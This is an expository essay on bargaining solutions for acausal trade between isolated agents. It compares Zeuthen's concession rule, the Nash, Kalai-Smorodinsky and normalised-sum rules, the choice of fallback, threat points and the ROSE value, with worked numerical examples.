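More ambitious openings would have made no difference. If the agents had started from (10, 0) and (0, 10), both would have conceded one step, then agent 2 would have conceded another, reaching the round 1 offers. But an agent can hurt itself by opening too generously. If agent 1 had opened with (4, 8.4), agent 2 would have conceded only as far as that offer and received 8.4.

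### Why the process reaches the Nash solution

In every round of the table, the agent with the lower Z is also the one whose offer has the lower product. This always holds. Measure both utilities from the disagreement point, and let agent 1's offer give the agents a₁ and a₂, and agent 2's offer give them b₁ and b₂. Agent 1 concedes when

1. (a₁ − b₁)/a₁ ≤ (b₂ − a₂)/b₂, which is Zeuthen's rule.
2. b₁/a₁ ≥ a₂/b₂, after subtracting both sides from 1.
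3. b₁b₂ ≥ a₁a₂, after multiplying by a₁b₂.

So the agent whose offer has the lower product always concedes, and an agent whose offer has the highest possible product never concedes to an offer with a lower one. On a curve like the one in the example, the agents approach the highest product from opposite sides and meet there.

The units in which each agent measures its utility don't affect its Z. Multiplying all of agent 1's utilities by ten multiplies the numerator and denominator of its Z by ten, so Z stays the same. The rule "gain equally" does depend on the units, which is why it was difficult to apply to Alice and Bob.

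Treutlein calculates the Nash solution for Alice and Bob directly. Alice spends about 1.85 of her 10 units on Bob, and Bob spends about 3.15 of his 5 on Alice. Alice ends up with 11.31 instead of 10, and Bob with 3.84 instead of 3.16. In the two-room example, the Nash solution is the equal deal. Its product is 0.25, compared with 0.20 for the lopsided efficient deals and 0.14 for the wasteful deal in which each gives 1.5.

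### Why would a rational agent follow Zeuthen's rule?

The algebra shows which deal Zeuthen's rule leads to, but not why an agent should follow the rule. In round 1, agent 1 should hold out if agent 2 is less than 78% likely to refuse, and agent 2 should hold out if agent 1 is less than 80% likely to refuse. How likely each agent is to refuse depends on how that agent reasons about the same problem.

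Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, discuss a compressed version in which the agents make one pair of offers and then decide, at the same time, whether to concede. If both concede, each gets only what the other offered it. With the offers from round 1, the payoffs are:

| | Agent 2 concedes | Agent 2 holds out |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 concedes** | 2, 1.9 | 2, 9.6 |
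| **Agent 1 holds out** | 9, 1.9 | 0, 0 |

This game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one agent concedes and the other holds out. In the third, agent 1 holds out with probability 0.80 and agent 2 with probability 0.78, so they end up with nothing about 62% of the time. Ordinary game theory does not determine which of the three the agents will reach.

Harsanyi chose by adding postulates, which Endriss (2006), in *Bilateral Negotiation*, lists:

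- Both agents follow the same strategy.
- Each can correctly estimate how likely the other is to refuse.
- An agent doesn't become more willing to concede when conceding would cost it more.
- An agent concedes only when that gives it higher expected utility.

Both agents must use the same strategy, which excludes a convention such as "agent 1 always gives way". The rule "the agent with the higher Z gives way" treats both alike, but it would make an agent concede because it now had more to lose by conceding, which the third postulate rules out. Zeuthen's rule is then almost the only one left.

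Endriss questions this derivation's assumption that agent 2's offer takes effect when agent 1 accepts it, since agent 2 might be accepting agent 1's offer at the same moment. If a coin flip then decides between the two offers, the highest acceptable risks in round 1 fall to 64% for agent 1 and 67% for agent 2. Agent 1's is still lower, and the coin flip never changes which agent's is lower.

A more serious limitation is that the postulates require more than self-interest, which is why Binmore and colleagues call them "semi-cooperative". Superrational agents have less trouble with the first postulate, since they already assume that agents who reason alike will choose alike. But this assumption helps only if the agents also see their situations as alike in the relevant respects, and Zeuthen's formula determines which respects are relevant.

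In the compressed version, if both agents know that Zeuthen's rule will settle any conflict between their offers, neither can gain by demanding too much at the start. Binmore and colleagues note that in equilibrium both agents then open by demanding the Nash solution, so the rule affects the outcome even though neither agent makes a concession.

### Running the negotiation in one's head

Even face-to-face bargaining may depend less on talking than it seems. In *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games*, Schelling (1958) imagines two players who can divide some money if their recorded offers are compatible when a bell rings at midnight. Recording an offer takes a little time, so there is a last moment when either player can start to change theirs, and at that moment neither can see the other's final offer. The talks therefore end with a round in which the players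 choose without communicating. If both can predict an efficient outcome for that round, neither has to accept less beforehand than that outcome would give them, so they may as well skip the talks.

Schelling warns that the silent round may have no predictable outcome, and that earlier talk can affect the round by suggesting an outcome. Agents in acausal trade have only the silent round. Each works out which pairs of utilities the two can produce, imagines both sides' offers and concessions, and carries out its own part of the final deal. Alice spends 1.85 units on Bob because her calculation ends there, and she expects Bob's to end with him spending 3.15 units on her.

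For their calculations to match, both agents must use the same utilities, feasible deals, disagreement point and rule. A mistake about any of these can lead them to different deals. In the worked example, suppose agent 2 believes it would get 2 without a deal, while agent 1 believes agent 2 would get 0. Agent 2's calculation then ends at about (5.16, 7.33), and agent 1's at (5.77, 6.67). The size of the steps can also matter. If agent 1 imagines concessions in whole units of u₁, it reaches (6, 6.4), but if agent 2 imagines whole units of u₂, it reaches about (5.48, 7). The agents can avoid this problem by maximising the product directly. The concessions are then a reason for choosing the deal, but neither agent has to simulate them.

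Ordinary negotiators also bluff about what they want or what they can do. Endriss gives an example with two postal workers, Ann and Bob, who both have letters for the same two addresses, one at distance 2 from the post office and one at distance 1. If they take one address each, whoever goes to the nearer one saves 4 units of travel and the other saves 2. Both splits give the same product of savings, so a coin decides and each expects to save 3. But if Bob hides his letter for the nearer address, going to the farther one appears to save him nothing, so the rule sends Ann there and Bob saves 4.

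Bob's lie works because Ann relies on what he tells her. Agents without contact rely on their models of each other instead, and if those models are accurate, a false claim can't change what they predict. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) excludes bluffing by assuming that each side fully knows the other's preferences. For people this is an idealisation, but acausal trade needs something close to it. An agent might still deceive others if it could shape the evidence they use to model it. Real stubbornness, unlike a bluff, would appear in an accurate model.

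Zeuthen's rule gives some protection against a stubborn partner. If agent 2 refused to move from (2, 9.6) in round 2, agent 1 would not concede either, because its Z is higher. The imagined negotiation would break down, each agent would act as if there were no deal, and both would get 0. Agent 2 therefore gains nothing by being predictably stubborn at that point.

The concession rule has a problem with ties. Suppose two agents can divide five indivisible units, and their offers have reached (3, 2) and (2, 3). Both products are 6 and both Zs are 1/3, so both agents should concede, although one concession would be enough. An agent that expects the other to concede does better by holding out, and if both hold out, they get nothing. According to Endriss, agents can make the rule stable by randomising in this last step, but then the negotiation sometimes breaks down.

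Endriss also describes a one-step protocol that avoids this problem. Each agent names a deal, the deal with the higher product of utilities wins, and a coin toss breaks ties. Isolated agents have no shared coin, but when utilities are additive, each agent can randomise within its own part of the world. This fills the gaps between deals, so only one pair of expected utilities has the highest product.

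### Support from axioms

Nash reached the same solution without describing any negotiation. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) distinguishes two ways of deriving a solution, from general properties that it should have and from a model of how the players negotiate. Using the first method, *The Bargaining Problem* relies on four conditions:

- Changing the scale or zero point of an agent's utilities doesn't change the deal.
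- If the situation is symmetric, both agents gain the same amount.
- No other available deal is better for both agents.
- If some of the deals that the agents would not have chosen become unavailable, their choice stays the same.

The last condition is usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Nash proves that only the deal with the highest product of gains satisfies all four conditions. The curve from the worked example illustrates the proof.

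1. Rescale the utilities so that the deal with the highest product, (5.77, 6.67), becomes (1, 1). The curve becomes v₂ = 1.5 − v₁²/2.
2. On this curve, v₁ + v₂ is never more than 2, and it equals 2 only at (1, 1). All the available deals therefore lie on or below the line v₁ + v₂ = 2.
3. Now imagine a larger, symmetric set of deals that contains all of these and has part of that line as its edge. In the larger set, symmetry and efficiency select (1, 1).
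4. Remove the added deals. Since (1, 1) is still available, the last condition says that the agents still choose it.

Step 2 works for any convex set of deals, meaning one that contains every mixture of its members. If some deal had v₁ + v₂ above 2, mixing a little of it with (1, 1) would give a product above 1, which contradicts 1 being the maximum.

Nash illustrates the result with Bill and Jack, who have nine possessions to barter between them. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, each on his own utility scale. Doubling all of Jack's utilities would not change the trade, so Bill's higher number does not show that he did better.

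*Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) faults the axiomatic method for providing no constructive framework for realistic negotiations. That matters less to agents who never negotiate. Their difficulty is that an agent may accept all four conditions and still have no evidence that its partner accepts them.

### Support from models of bargaining

In a game the economist Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1982, two players take turns making offers. In one version, each refusal carries a small risk that the bargaining ends with no deal. Binmore and colleagues explain that, under mild conditions, this game has only one equilibrium in which neither player relies on threats it would not want to carry out. In that equilibrium, each player offers the other exactly what it could expect from refusing, and the second player accepts the first offer.

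Suppose the agents bargain over the curve in the worked example, and each refusal carries a 10% risk of breakdown. If agent 1 goes first, it proposes about (6.07, 6.31). If agent 2 goes first, it proposes about (5.47, 7.01). The product of the two agents' payoffs is the same in both offers, about 38.3. With a 1% risk, the offers are about (5.80, 6.63) and (5.74, 6.70). As the risk approaches zero, the advantage of going first disappears and both offers approach the Nash solution.

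This is partly independent of Nash's axioms. Rubinstein's game assumes neither efficiency nor independence of irrelevant alternatives, but its equilibrium has both properties as the risk of breakdown approaches zero. But both approaches assume symmetry, which in the game comes from alternating turns and an equal risk of breakdown. If the players discount future payoffs instead of facing a risk of breakdown, the more patient player gets more. When two players divide a dollar and one discounts the future at twice the rate of the other, the less patient player's share approaches a third as the time between offers shrinks. If only one player can make offers, that player has all the bargaining power.

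The equilibrium is also unique only under certain assumptions. Binmore and colleagues point out that any division can be an equilibrium if the dollar can be divided only into whole cents and the players are patient enough. Isolated agents have no actual turns or deadlines from which to work out which version of the game to imagine. The game supports the Nash solution for them only if they have some reason to imagine the symmetric version.

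Nash's own model of negotiation, the demand game, is closer to their situation. Both players state demands at the same time. Each gets what it demanded if the demands are compatible, and its disagreement utility if they are not. Any efficient deal that leaves neither player worse off is an equilibrium, because a player that demanded more would get only its disagreement utility. To narrow these equilibria down, Nash made the players slightly unsure which demands are compatible. As the uncertainty shrinks, every equilibrium with some chance of agreement approaches the Nash solution.

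The reason is that each player now balances a higher demand against a lower chance of getting it. At the best demand, asking for 1% more reduces the chance of agreement by about 1%. Both players can be at their best demands only if a 1% increase by either would overshoot the edge of the feasible set by the same amount. Near that edge, this happens only at the Nash solution. But the players must have the same uncertainty. The game also assumes that compatible demands are honoured, whereas isolated agents have to rely on correlation or accurate prediction.

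Treutlein notes that research of this kind has supported the Nash solution only in causal bargaining. He hopes for similar results in acausal bargaining and cites Oesterheld's simulating program as a sign that they may be possible.

### A price for utility

Another argument for the Nash solution treats acausal trade like ordinary trade. Let x and y be the gains that a deal gives agents 1 and 2 over no deal, and let p be the price of one unit of agent 1's utility in units of agent 2's. In a satisfactory trade, the two gains should have equal value at that price, so that px = y, and no other deal should have a higher total value, px + y.

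Only the Nash solution meets both criteria. For a deal with gains x and y, the first criterion sets the price at y/x, so the total value is 2y. For any other deal with gains x′ and y′, the second criterion requires (y/x)x′ + y′ ≤ 2y, or x′/x + y′/y ≤ 2. Two positive numbers that add up to at most 2 have a product of at most 1, so x′y′ can't exceed xy.

The converse also holds. Mixing a small share of any other deal (x′, y′) into the deal with the highest product (x, y) can't raise the product, so y(x′ − x) + x(y′ − y) ≤ 0. Dividing by x shows that the other deal has no higher value at the price y/x. In the worked example, this price is 6.67/5.77, or about 1.15. It is also the rate at which agent 2 gains utility when agent 1 gives up a little at that point on the curve.

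The proof is sound, but the comparison with a market is inexact. In a market, what the traders hand over has equal value, whereas the proof requires their net gains to have equal value. For Alice and Bob, these conditions lead to different deals. At a market price of about 1.83 units of Alice's utility for one of Bob's, Alice would spend 1.67 units on Bob and he would spend 3.33 on her, leaving Alice with 11.67 and Bob with 3.65. Under the Nash solution, they get 11.31 and 3.84. Both deals are efficient, but an agent who took the market comparison literally would choose a different deal from one who used the proof.

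The argument therefore shows that the Nash solution has an attractive property, but not that isolated agents would use it. Nobody announces a price to them, and they can calculate this one only after choosing the deal. An agent needs a separate reason to think its partner also wants the gains to balance. The argument also leaves open how to determine what would happen without a deal, since a game may have several Nash equilibria, and using minimax payoffs would bring in blackmail. It would also have to be extended to more than two agents, perhaps by using Shapley values, which credit each member of a group with its average contribution.

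### Would isolated agents choose the same rule?

The concession rule, the axioms and the symmetric bargaining games all treat the agents alike once their utilities are given. Schelling argues that rationality doesn't require equal treatment. Suppose two players can share $100 and readily agree on $80 for one and $20 for the other. Each expected this division and knew that the other expected it. An observer can find no error in their reasoning, because both expectations were correct.

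In Schelling's view, the players need some clue that leads them to the same deal, and symmetry is only one possible clue. People are often good at finding such clues. When Schelling asked people to try to choose the same positive number without communicating, about 40% chose the same one. An outcome that people choose because they expect others to choose it is now called a Schelling point, or focal point.

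Schelling thinks the Nash solution may appeal to people because it is such a point. In one of his thought experiments, two partners see the graph of a bargaining problem and win the same prize if they independently pick the same efficient deal. They have no conflict of interest, so fairness and bargaining power are irrelevant. He conjectures that people familiar with Nash's theory would still choose the Nash solution, because they need some way to arrive at a single point. But a printer's dot on the curve, or a deal in round numbers, could attract them instead.

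This fits acausal trade better than it fits most human bargaining. Agents in distant parts of the universe share no printed graphs, customs or currencies, so mathematics may be their best source of clues. Treutlein similarly suggests the Nash solution as a Schelling point for ECL because it is simple, follows from plausible axioms and is likely to be discovered early. He adds that other superrational agents are more likely to think of solutions that economists have already found. However, the evidence comes only from humans, and he acknowledges that the Nash solution may have benefited from Nash's fame and the order of discovery. Schelling observes that even human mathematicians have proposed conflicting solutions.

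Usher (2008), in *Mysterious Bargaining*, doubts that formal models can predict which bargains people will strike, or guarantee that they will strike any. He argues that whatever confidence we have in bargaining must come from experience, not theorems. Isolated agents have no experience of bargaining with each other, so their confidence would have to come from somewhere else. An agent that can model its partner in detail can check whether the partner uses the Nash solution. In ECL, an agent has to infer this mainly from its own reasoning, and finding the Nash solution natural is evidence about its partner only to the extent that the two resemble each other.

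## How much depends on the bargaining rule and on the fallback?

An agent can't be sure that its partner uses the Nash solution, so it matters how far another rule would move the deal. On the curve u₂ = 10 − u₁²/10, with no deal worth (0, 0), three rules lead to these deals:

| Rule | Deal it selects | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Highest product of gains | 5.77 | 6.67 |
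| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Equal fractions of each agent's best possible gain | 6.18 | 6.18 |
| Normalised sum | Highest sum of those fractions | 5.00 | 7.50 |

All three deals are efficient, so as long as both agents use the same rule, the choice of rule only affects how much each agent gets. Agent 1 gets 24% more under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution than under the normalised sum, while agent 2 gets 21% more under the normalised sum.

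Every efficient deal on a curve like this one maximises some weighted sum of the two utilities, so choosing a deal amounts to setting an exchange rate between them. People who disagree about which bargaining rule to use are disagreeing about which rate is fair. At the Nash solution, a unit of agent 1's utility counts as much as 1.15 units of agent 2's. The rate is 1.24 at the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and exactly 1 at the normalised sum.

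### Equal shares of the best possible gain

The solution that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 first finds the most each agent could gain from a deal that leaves the other no worse off than with no deal. It then selects the efficient deal that gives both agents the same fraction of their own maximum gain. On the curve, each agent could gain at most 10, and each gets 61.8% of that.

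The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is based on the idea that an agent with better prospects should do better. The Nash solution can violate this principle. Suppose the efficient deals lie on two straight lines, from (0, 10) to (7.5, 7.5) and from there to (10, 0). Both rules select (7.5, 7.5). Now suppose better deals become available, so that the efficient deals lie on a single line from (0, 10) to (10, 7). For any amount that agent 1 gets, agent 2 can now get at least as much as before, and usually more. Yet the Nash solution moves to (10, 7), so agent 2 loses 0.5 because the options improved. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to about (7.69, 7.69), and both agents gain.

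Treutlein rejects this idea of fairness. He considers a deal unfair when some agents contribute little and gain a lot, and a high maximum gain doesn't show how much an agent contributes. He also gives a three-agent example in which the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution seems to give the wrong result. Agents 1 and 2 have the same utility function, so whatever benefits one benefits the other equally. Without a deal, the three agents get (2, 2, 1), and a deal would give them one more unit to divide between the shared goal and agent 3's goal.

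Each agent could gain at most 1, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives everyone a gain of ½, and the payoffs are (2.5, 2.5, 1.5). The shared goal gets half of the surplus although two of the three agents hold it. Under the Nash solution, if the shared goal gets x, the product of gains is x · x · (1 − x). This is highest at x = ⅔, which gives payoffs of about (2.67, 2.67, 1.33). (Treutlein prints the last figure as 2.3, which would require more surplus than there is.) The shared goal then gets as much under the Nash solution as two separate goals would have received together.

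If nine agents shared a goal and a tenth had a different one, the Nash solution would give the shared goal 90% of the surplus, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would give it half. Whether this counts in favour of the Nash solution depends on whether agents or goals have a claim to the surplus. The 90% share seems right if the nine agents exist independently. But the Nash solution, unlike the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, would give an agent that could copy itself a reason to do so before the bargaining started.

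Treutlein has other reasons for preferring the Nash solution. If some agents' payoffs stay fixed and the others renegotiate, the Nash solution gives those others the same deal as before. He also thinks the axioms that support the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for more than two agents seem contrived, which would make distant agents less likely to arrive at that solution.

### Adding up utilities

Armstrong's *Gains from trade* (2013) starts from the idea that a deal should reflect the agents' relative power. Its example is a deal between a galaxy-spanning republic and a slug that owns at most one leaf. If the two put their utilities on a common scale and weighted them equally, the slug might get a sizeable part of the galaxy's output.

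Armstrong instead rescales each agent's utility function so that making no deal is worth 0 and fully controlling the other agent's decisions is worth 1. Both agents then maximise the sum. Because the republic could gain only a leaf and the slug could gain a galaxy, rescaling multiplies the republic's utility by a huge factor and shrinks the slug's to almost nothing. The sum therefore mostly reflects what the republic wants.

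Each agent's largest possible gain on the curve is 10, so maximising the rescaled sum means maximising u₁ + u₂. A small increase in u₁ lowers u₂ by less than that increase until u₁ reaches 5, and by more after that. The rule therefore selects (5, 7.5).

Armstrong's main argument for the normalised sum is about expected utility. An agent that knows nothing about its future partners may be equally likely to end up on either side of a deal like this one. It would then expect 6.25 from the normalised sum, 6.22 from the Nash solution and 6.18 from the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The normalised sum can never do worse on this measure, but here its advantage is at most about 1%.

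In return, an agent has to accept some deals that leave it worse off than no deal. In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai describes two agents who each own one unit of a divisible resource. Agent 1 values every unit equally. Agent 2 does too up to one unit, but values the next 0.9 units a ninth as much and has no use for more. Owning everything would raise agent 1's utility by 1 and agent 2's by only 0.1. Rescaling therefore multiplies agent 2's utility by ten, which makes its extra resources count for 10/9 per unit. The sum of the rescaled utilities is highest when agent 1 hands over 0.9 of its unit.

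Small differences can also completely change the outcome under this rule. If both agents value resources equally and one owns 1.01 units and the other 0.99, the richer agent gets everything. If the poorer agent had owned slightly more than 1.01 units, it would have got everything instead.

Armstrong replies that such losses should be rare, and that agents could restrict the rule to deals that benefit both, although this would lower their expected gains. But the expected-gain argument depends on agents knowing almost nothing about their partners. Wei Dai points out that an agent who expects either a slightly richer partner or one with almost nothing would lose everything half the time and gain very little otherwise. Agents in acausal trade need some idea of who their partners are. Treutlein argues that an agent who expects to lose from a compromise will not join it.

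The slug example doesn't justify accepting losses either. If no agent may end up worse off than it would be without a deal, the republic never gives up more than the slug's leaf is worth to the republic. This limits the slug's gains under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions as well.

Oesterheld suggests another way to add up utilities for ECL, rescaling them first so that each has the same variance across the possible outcomes. Treutlein reports that William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord defend this method as giving everyone an equal vote. Under strong assumptions of ignorance, each agent is then equally likely to change which option wins.

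However, the variance depends on which outcomes one includes and how much weight each gets. If every value of u₁ from 0 to 10 on the curve gets equal weight, this rule selects about (5.16, 7.33). If every value of u₂ gets equal weight instead, it selects about (6.12, 6.25). Isolated agents would have to choose the same weights, and the bargaining problem does not determine which ones.

Treutlein also gives an example in which equalising the variance harms one agent. Each agent has two actions, and the first figure in each cell is agent 1's utility.

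| | Agent 2 pursues its own goals | Agent 2 takes its other action |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 pursues its own goals** | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| **Agent 1 helps agent 2** | −1, 3 | −4, 2 |

If all four outcomes count equally, the two utility functions already have the same variance, so the rule adds them up. The totals are 0 and −4 in the first row, and 2 and −2 in the second. Under the rule, agent 1 therefore helps and loses 1, and agent 2 does nothing in return. This case is extreme because agent 2 has nothing to offer, so no deal would benefit both. But a rule for trade should at least not require one-sided help when no trade is possible.

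None of the three main rules protects agents from lies. Armstrong's *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (2013) shows that an agent who knows everyone's preferences can obtain any single outcome that the rule allows by understating its utility for every other outcome until none of them qualifies. On the curve, agent 2 could get (1, 9.9) by claiming that every other deal is worse for it than no deal. If both agents lie like this, they usually end up with no deal. Like bluffing, this is less of a problem between agents who model each other accurately, but an agent that could really change its preferences before anyone modelled it could still do something similar.

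### What happens without a deal?

All three rules measure gains from the disagreement point, or fallback. Moving the fallback changes the deal even though the fallback never happens.

| Rule | Fallback (0, 0) | Fallback (0, 5) | Fallback (−5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 5.77, 6.67 | 4.08, 8.33 | 4.34, 8.11 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 6.18, 6.18 | 4.37, 8.09 | 5.49, 6.99 |
| Normalised sum | 5.00, 7.50 | 3.54, 8.75 | 3.33, 8.89 |

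If agent 2 can get 5 without a deal instead of 0, agent 1 loses between 1.46 and 1.81, depending on the rule. With the original fallback, agent 1 loses at most 1.18 from a switch of rules. Agent 1 also loses under every rule if its own fallback drops to −5. The fallback therefore matters at least as much as the rule in these cases, and agent 2 would benefit from making agent 1's fallback worse.

In ordinary bargaining, the fallback is whatever happens after talks break down, which Esteban and Sakovics describe as the outcome of a presumably wasteful interaction. Agents that cannot communicate have no talks to break down. To work out what it would get without a deal, agent 1 has to predict how its partner would behave in a situation that neither of them will observe.

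The most obvious fallback is for each agent to pursue its own goals. With additive utilities, this outcome is the game's Nash equilibrium, and it is unique except for ties. If an agent has two actions that are equally good for itself but not for its partner, its own goals don't determine the partner's fallback payoff.

Another fallback is each agent's minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the other agent can hold it to. A third, which Nash proposed in 1953, is now called the threat point. Each agent first chooses what it would do without a deal, and the Nash solution then determines the deal from the resulting fallback payoffs. At the threat point, neither agent could get a better deal by choosing a different fallback action.

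These two fallbacks allow for harm as well as for a refusal to help. An agent can harm another without any contact by producing something in its own part of the world that the other disvalues. Treutlein has an example with the following payoffs, to which descriptive labels are easy to add:

| | Agent 2 helps | Agent 2 does nothing | Agent 2 harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 helps** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
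| **Agent 1 does nothing** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

Doing nothing is always better for agent 1 than helping, and agent 2's best reply is to do nothing too, so the equilibrium is (3, 3). If agent 2 harms agent 1 instead, agent 1's payoff falls by 6 and agent 2's falls by 1. (These payoffs aren't quite additive. Changing the −4, 2 to −4, 4 would make them so, without affecting any of the results below.)

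With (3, 3) as the fallback, the Nash solution is for both agents to help, and each gets 4. But agent 2 gets a better deal if its fallback action is to harm. Agent 1 would still do nothing, because helping would only worsen its own fallback. The threat point is therefore (−3, 2).

The resulting deal is one of the efficient deals between (2, 5) and (4, 4), in which agent 1 helps and agent 2 randomises between helping and doing nothing. If agent 2 helps with probability t, agent 1 gets 2 + 2t and agent 2 gets 5 − t, so their gains over the threat point are 5 + 2t and 3 − t. The product of these gains is highest at t = ¼, where the gains are (5.5, 2.75) and the payoffs are (2.5, 4.75). Agent 1 therefore gets less than the 3 it would get at the equilibrium without any deal.

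The minimax fallback is even worse for agent 1. Agent 2 can hold agent 1 to −3, and agent 1 can't push agent 2 below 3, so the fallback is (−3, 3) and the Nash solution is (2, 5). But the two fallback payoffs require different actions from agent 2. When agent 1 looks after itself, agent 2 has to harm it to hold it to −3, but has to do nothing to get 3. The threat point, unlike the minimax fallback, includes what agent 2 loses by carrying out its threat.

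| Fallback | Payoffs without a deal | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent pursues its own goals | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Threat point | −3, 2 | 2.5, 4.75 |
| Minimax payoffs | −3, 3 | 2, 5 |

### Why threats pay

Nash supported the threat point with axioms as well as with a model of bargaining. One axiom is that a player can't do better by having fewer options. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* rejects a similar assumption using the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel can only go straight, so any sensible opponent will swerve. This driver therefore does better than one who could also have swerved.

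Diffractor's main target is the CoCo value, a rule for players who can pay each other. The players maximise their total payoff and split it according to an imagined fight, in which each tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. In Treutlein's example, the highest possible total is 8. In the fight, agent 1 does nothing and agent 2 harms it, which leaves agent 2's payoff 5 higher than agent 1's. The CoCo value keeps this difference when splitting the 8, so agent 2 gets 6.5 and agent 1 gets 1.5. If agent 2 couldn't harm agent 1, they would get 4 each.

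A rule like this rewards agents for inventing new ways to hurt each other. Suppose one player gains an option that it doesn't care about using but that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid. The first player can then demand $500 for not using it. Players who reach a deal never carry out these threats, but being able to make them still affects the terms.

Diffractor's first remedy is to use a correlated equilibrium as the fallback. In such an equilibrium, players may coordinate through a shared source of randomness, and no player gains by departing from its part if the others keep to theirs. The problems Diffractor sees are that a game may have many such equilibria and that it is unclear how to extend the idea to larger groups.

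For isolated agents with additive utilities, the first problem almost disappears because each agent's best action doesn't depend on what the others do. The second problem remains. Treutlein shows that with three agents, the equilibrium fallback can make it impossible to find a deal that no subgroup would rather leave.

### The ROSE value

In 2022, Diffractor proposed a more ambitious remedy, the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value. Like the CoCo value, it starts with players who can pay each other. It averages the results of the two possible orders of play, in each of which one player moves first and the other responds in its own interest.

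In Treutlein's example, with payments allowed, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Suppose that agent 1 moves first and does nothing. Left alone, agent 2 would also do nothing and get 3.
2. If agent 2 helped instead, the payoffs would be 5 and 2, for a total of 7. Agent 1 can pay agent 2 just enough to bring it up to 3 and keep 4 for itself. By helping first, agent 1 could secure only 3 in this way.
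3. Agent 2 can then suggest that both help, which raises the total to 8. It guarantees agent 1 its 4 and keeps the remaining 4.
4. If agent 2 moves first, the same reasoning gives each of them 4. The ROSE value is therefore (4, 4).

Harming agent 1 doesn't improve agent 2's position as first mover, because it reduces the total to be shared as well as what agent 1 would accept. In general, let M be the highest possible total. Let S₁ be the most agent 1 can extract by moving first, which is the highest total available after its move minus what agent 2 could get by responding selfishly. If S₂ is defined the same way for agent 2, agent 1's ROSE value is M/2 + (S₁ − S₂)/2. Here M is 8, and S₁ and S₂ are both 4.

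Diffractor calls a value threat-resistant if it stays the same when every player gets buttons that destroy the others' utility without reducing their own. The ROSE value is threat-resistant. If agent 2's only action is to destroy 100 units of agent 1's utility, the available total and agent 1's selfish payoff both fall by 100, so the difference between them, which is what agent 2 can extract, remains 4.

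But this protects only against harm that doesn't depend on how the victim responds. Suppose agent 2 has a new option that makes agent 1 lose six units if agent 1 does nothing and has no effect if agent 1 helps. If agent 2 moves first with this option, agent 1's selfish response is to help and get 2. The total is then 7, so agent 2 can extract 5 instead of 4, and the ROSE value moves to (3.5, 4.5). A penalty of 600 would have the same effect as a penalty of 6. Conditional threats can still benefit the agent that makes them, but making them more severe eventually stops increasing that benefit.

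This weakness matters for acausal trade because agents can make conditional threats even without contact. An agent's policy might be to harm anyone it predicts will refuse its terms, and an agent that reads its partner's code could carry out such a policy.

When the agents have no common currency, the ROSE value uses an imaginary one, with an exchange rate that depends on the deal. At each efficient deal, the slope of the curve of efficient deals gives the rate at which one agent's utility converts into the other's. The agents use this rate to calculate what they would get if one of them moved first, and what they would get if the other did. A deal is a ROSE point if the average of these two results is that same deal.

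On the original curve, (6.67, 5.56) is such a point. One unit of agent 1's utility is worth 1.33 units of agent 2's there. At that rate, agent 2 gets 1.11 if agent 1 takes its maximum of 10, and agent 1 gets 3.33 if agent 2 takes 10. Averaging the two cases gives 6.67 for agent 1 and 5.56 for agent 2. Both agents do better than if they tossed a coin and let the winner choose, which would give each 5 on average.

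If agent 1's fallback falls to −5, this deal doesn't change, whereas agent 1 gets less under the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and normalised-sum rules. If agent 2's fallback rises to 5, the deal changes to about (4.71, 7.78), because agent 1 can no longer demand more than 7.07. Each agent's fallback limits how much the other can demand, but making a partner's fallback worse helps an agent only if it raises that limit.

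The ROSE value has less theory behind it than the Nash solution. Diffractor proves that it is the only value with certain attractive properties in a simple case, where one player's only choice is how much to pay the other, but there is no equally satisfying proof for games in general. A bargaining problem can also have several ROSE points, and Diffractor gives an example with three. Players could bargain again over which one to use, but isolated agents would have to imagine that round too.

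### Should a threat count if nobody can send it?

One argument for counting threats is that the ability to do harm is a form of power. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, examine a way of valuing each player's position that takes into account its ability to threaten the others. They note that "spoilers" can hold valuable positions because of the losses they could inflict. A rule that ignores threats might describe how agents ought to bargain without predicting what they will do.

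Agents can also make threats without communicating. An agent's policy includes what it would do without a deal, and a partner that models the agent well can predict this. A commenter on Diffractor's proposal argues that agents using decision theories such as FDT have no reason to dismiss a threat just because carrying it out would hurt the agent making it. Such agents evaluate whole policies, and a policy of harming those who refuse may have good results if nobody refuses.

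Belief in a threat can also be self-consistent. Treutlein proves that the deal based on the threat point is a dependency equilibrium. In his example, agent 1 might believe that if it departs from the deal, agent 2 will almost certainly harm it. Agent 1 would then expect at most −3 from departing and 2.5 from complying, so it would comply. As with other dependency equilibria, this doesn't explain why agent 2 would respond that way.

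However, agents can also have policies for responding to threats. If agent 1 predictably ignores threats, agent 2 would lose one unit by harming it and gain nothing. Agent 2 therefore does better to bargain from (3, 3), and both get 4. Treutlein thinks that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion and should not measure their gains from a threatened outcome. He also doubts that humans could credibly commit to carrying out such threats.

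An agent that refuses threats but accepts trades needs a way to tell them apart. Armstrong's test is whether a proposal makes the other agent's default better or worse. Walking away from a deal only restores the default, but the harm in Treutlein's example leaves agent 1 at −3 instead of 3. The test works only if both agents agree on the default.

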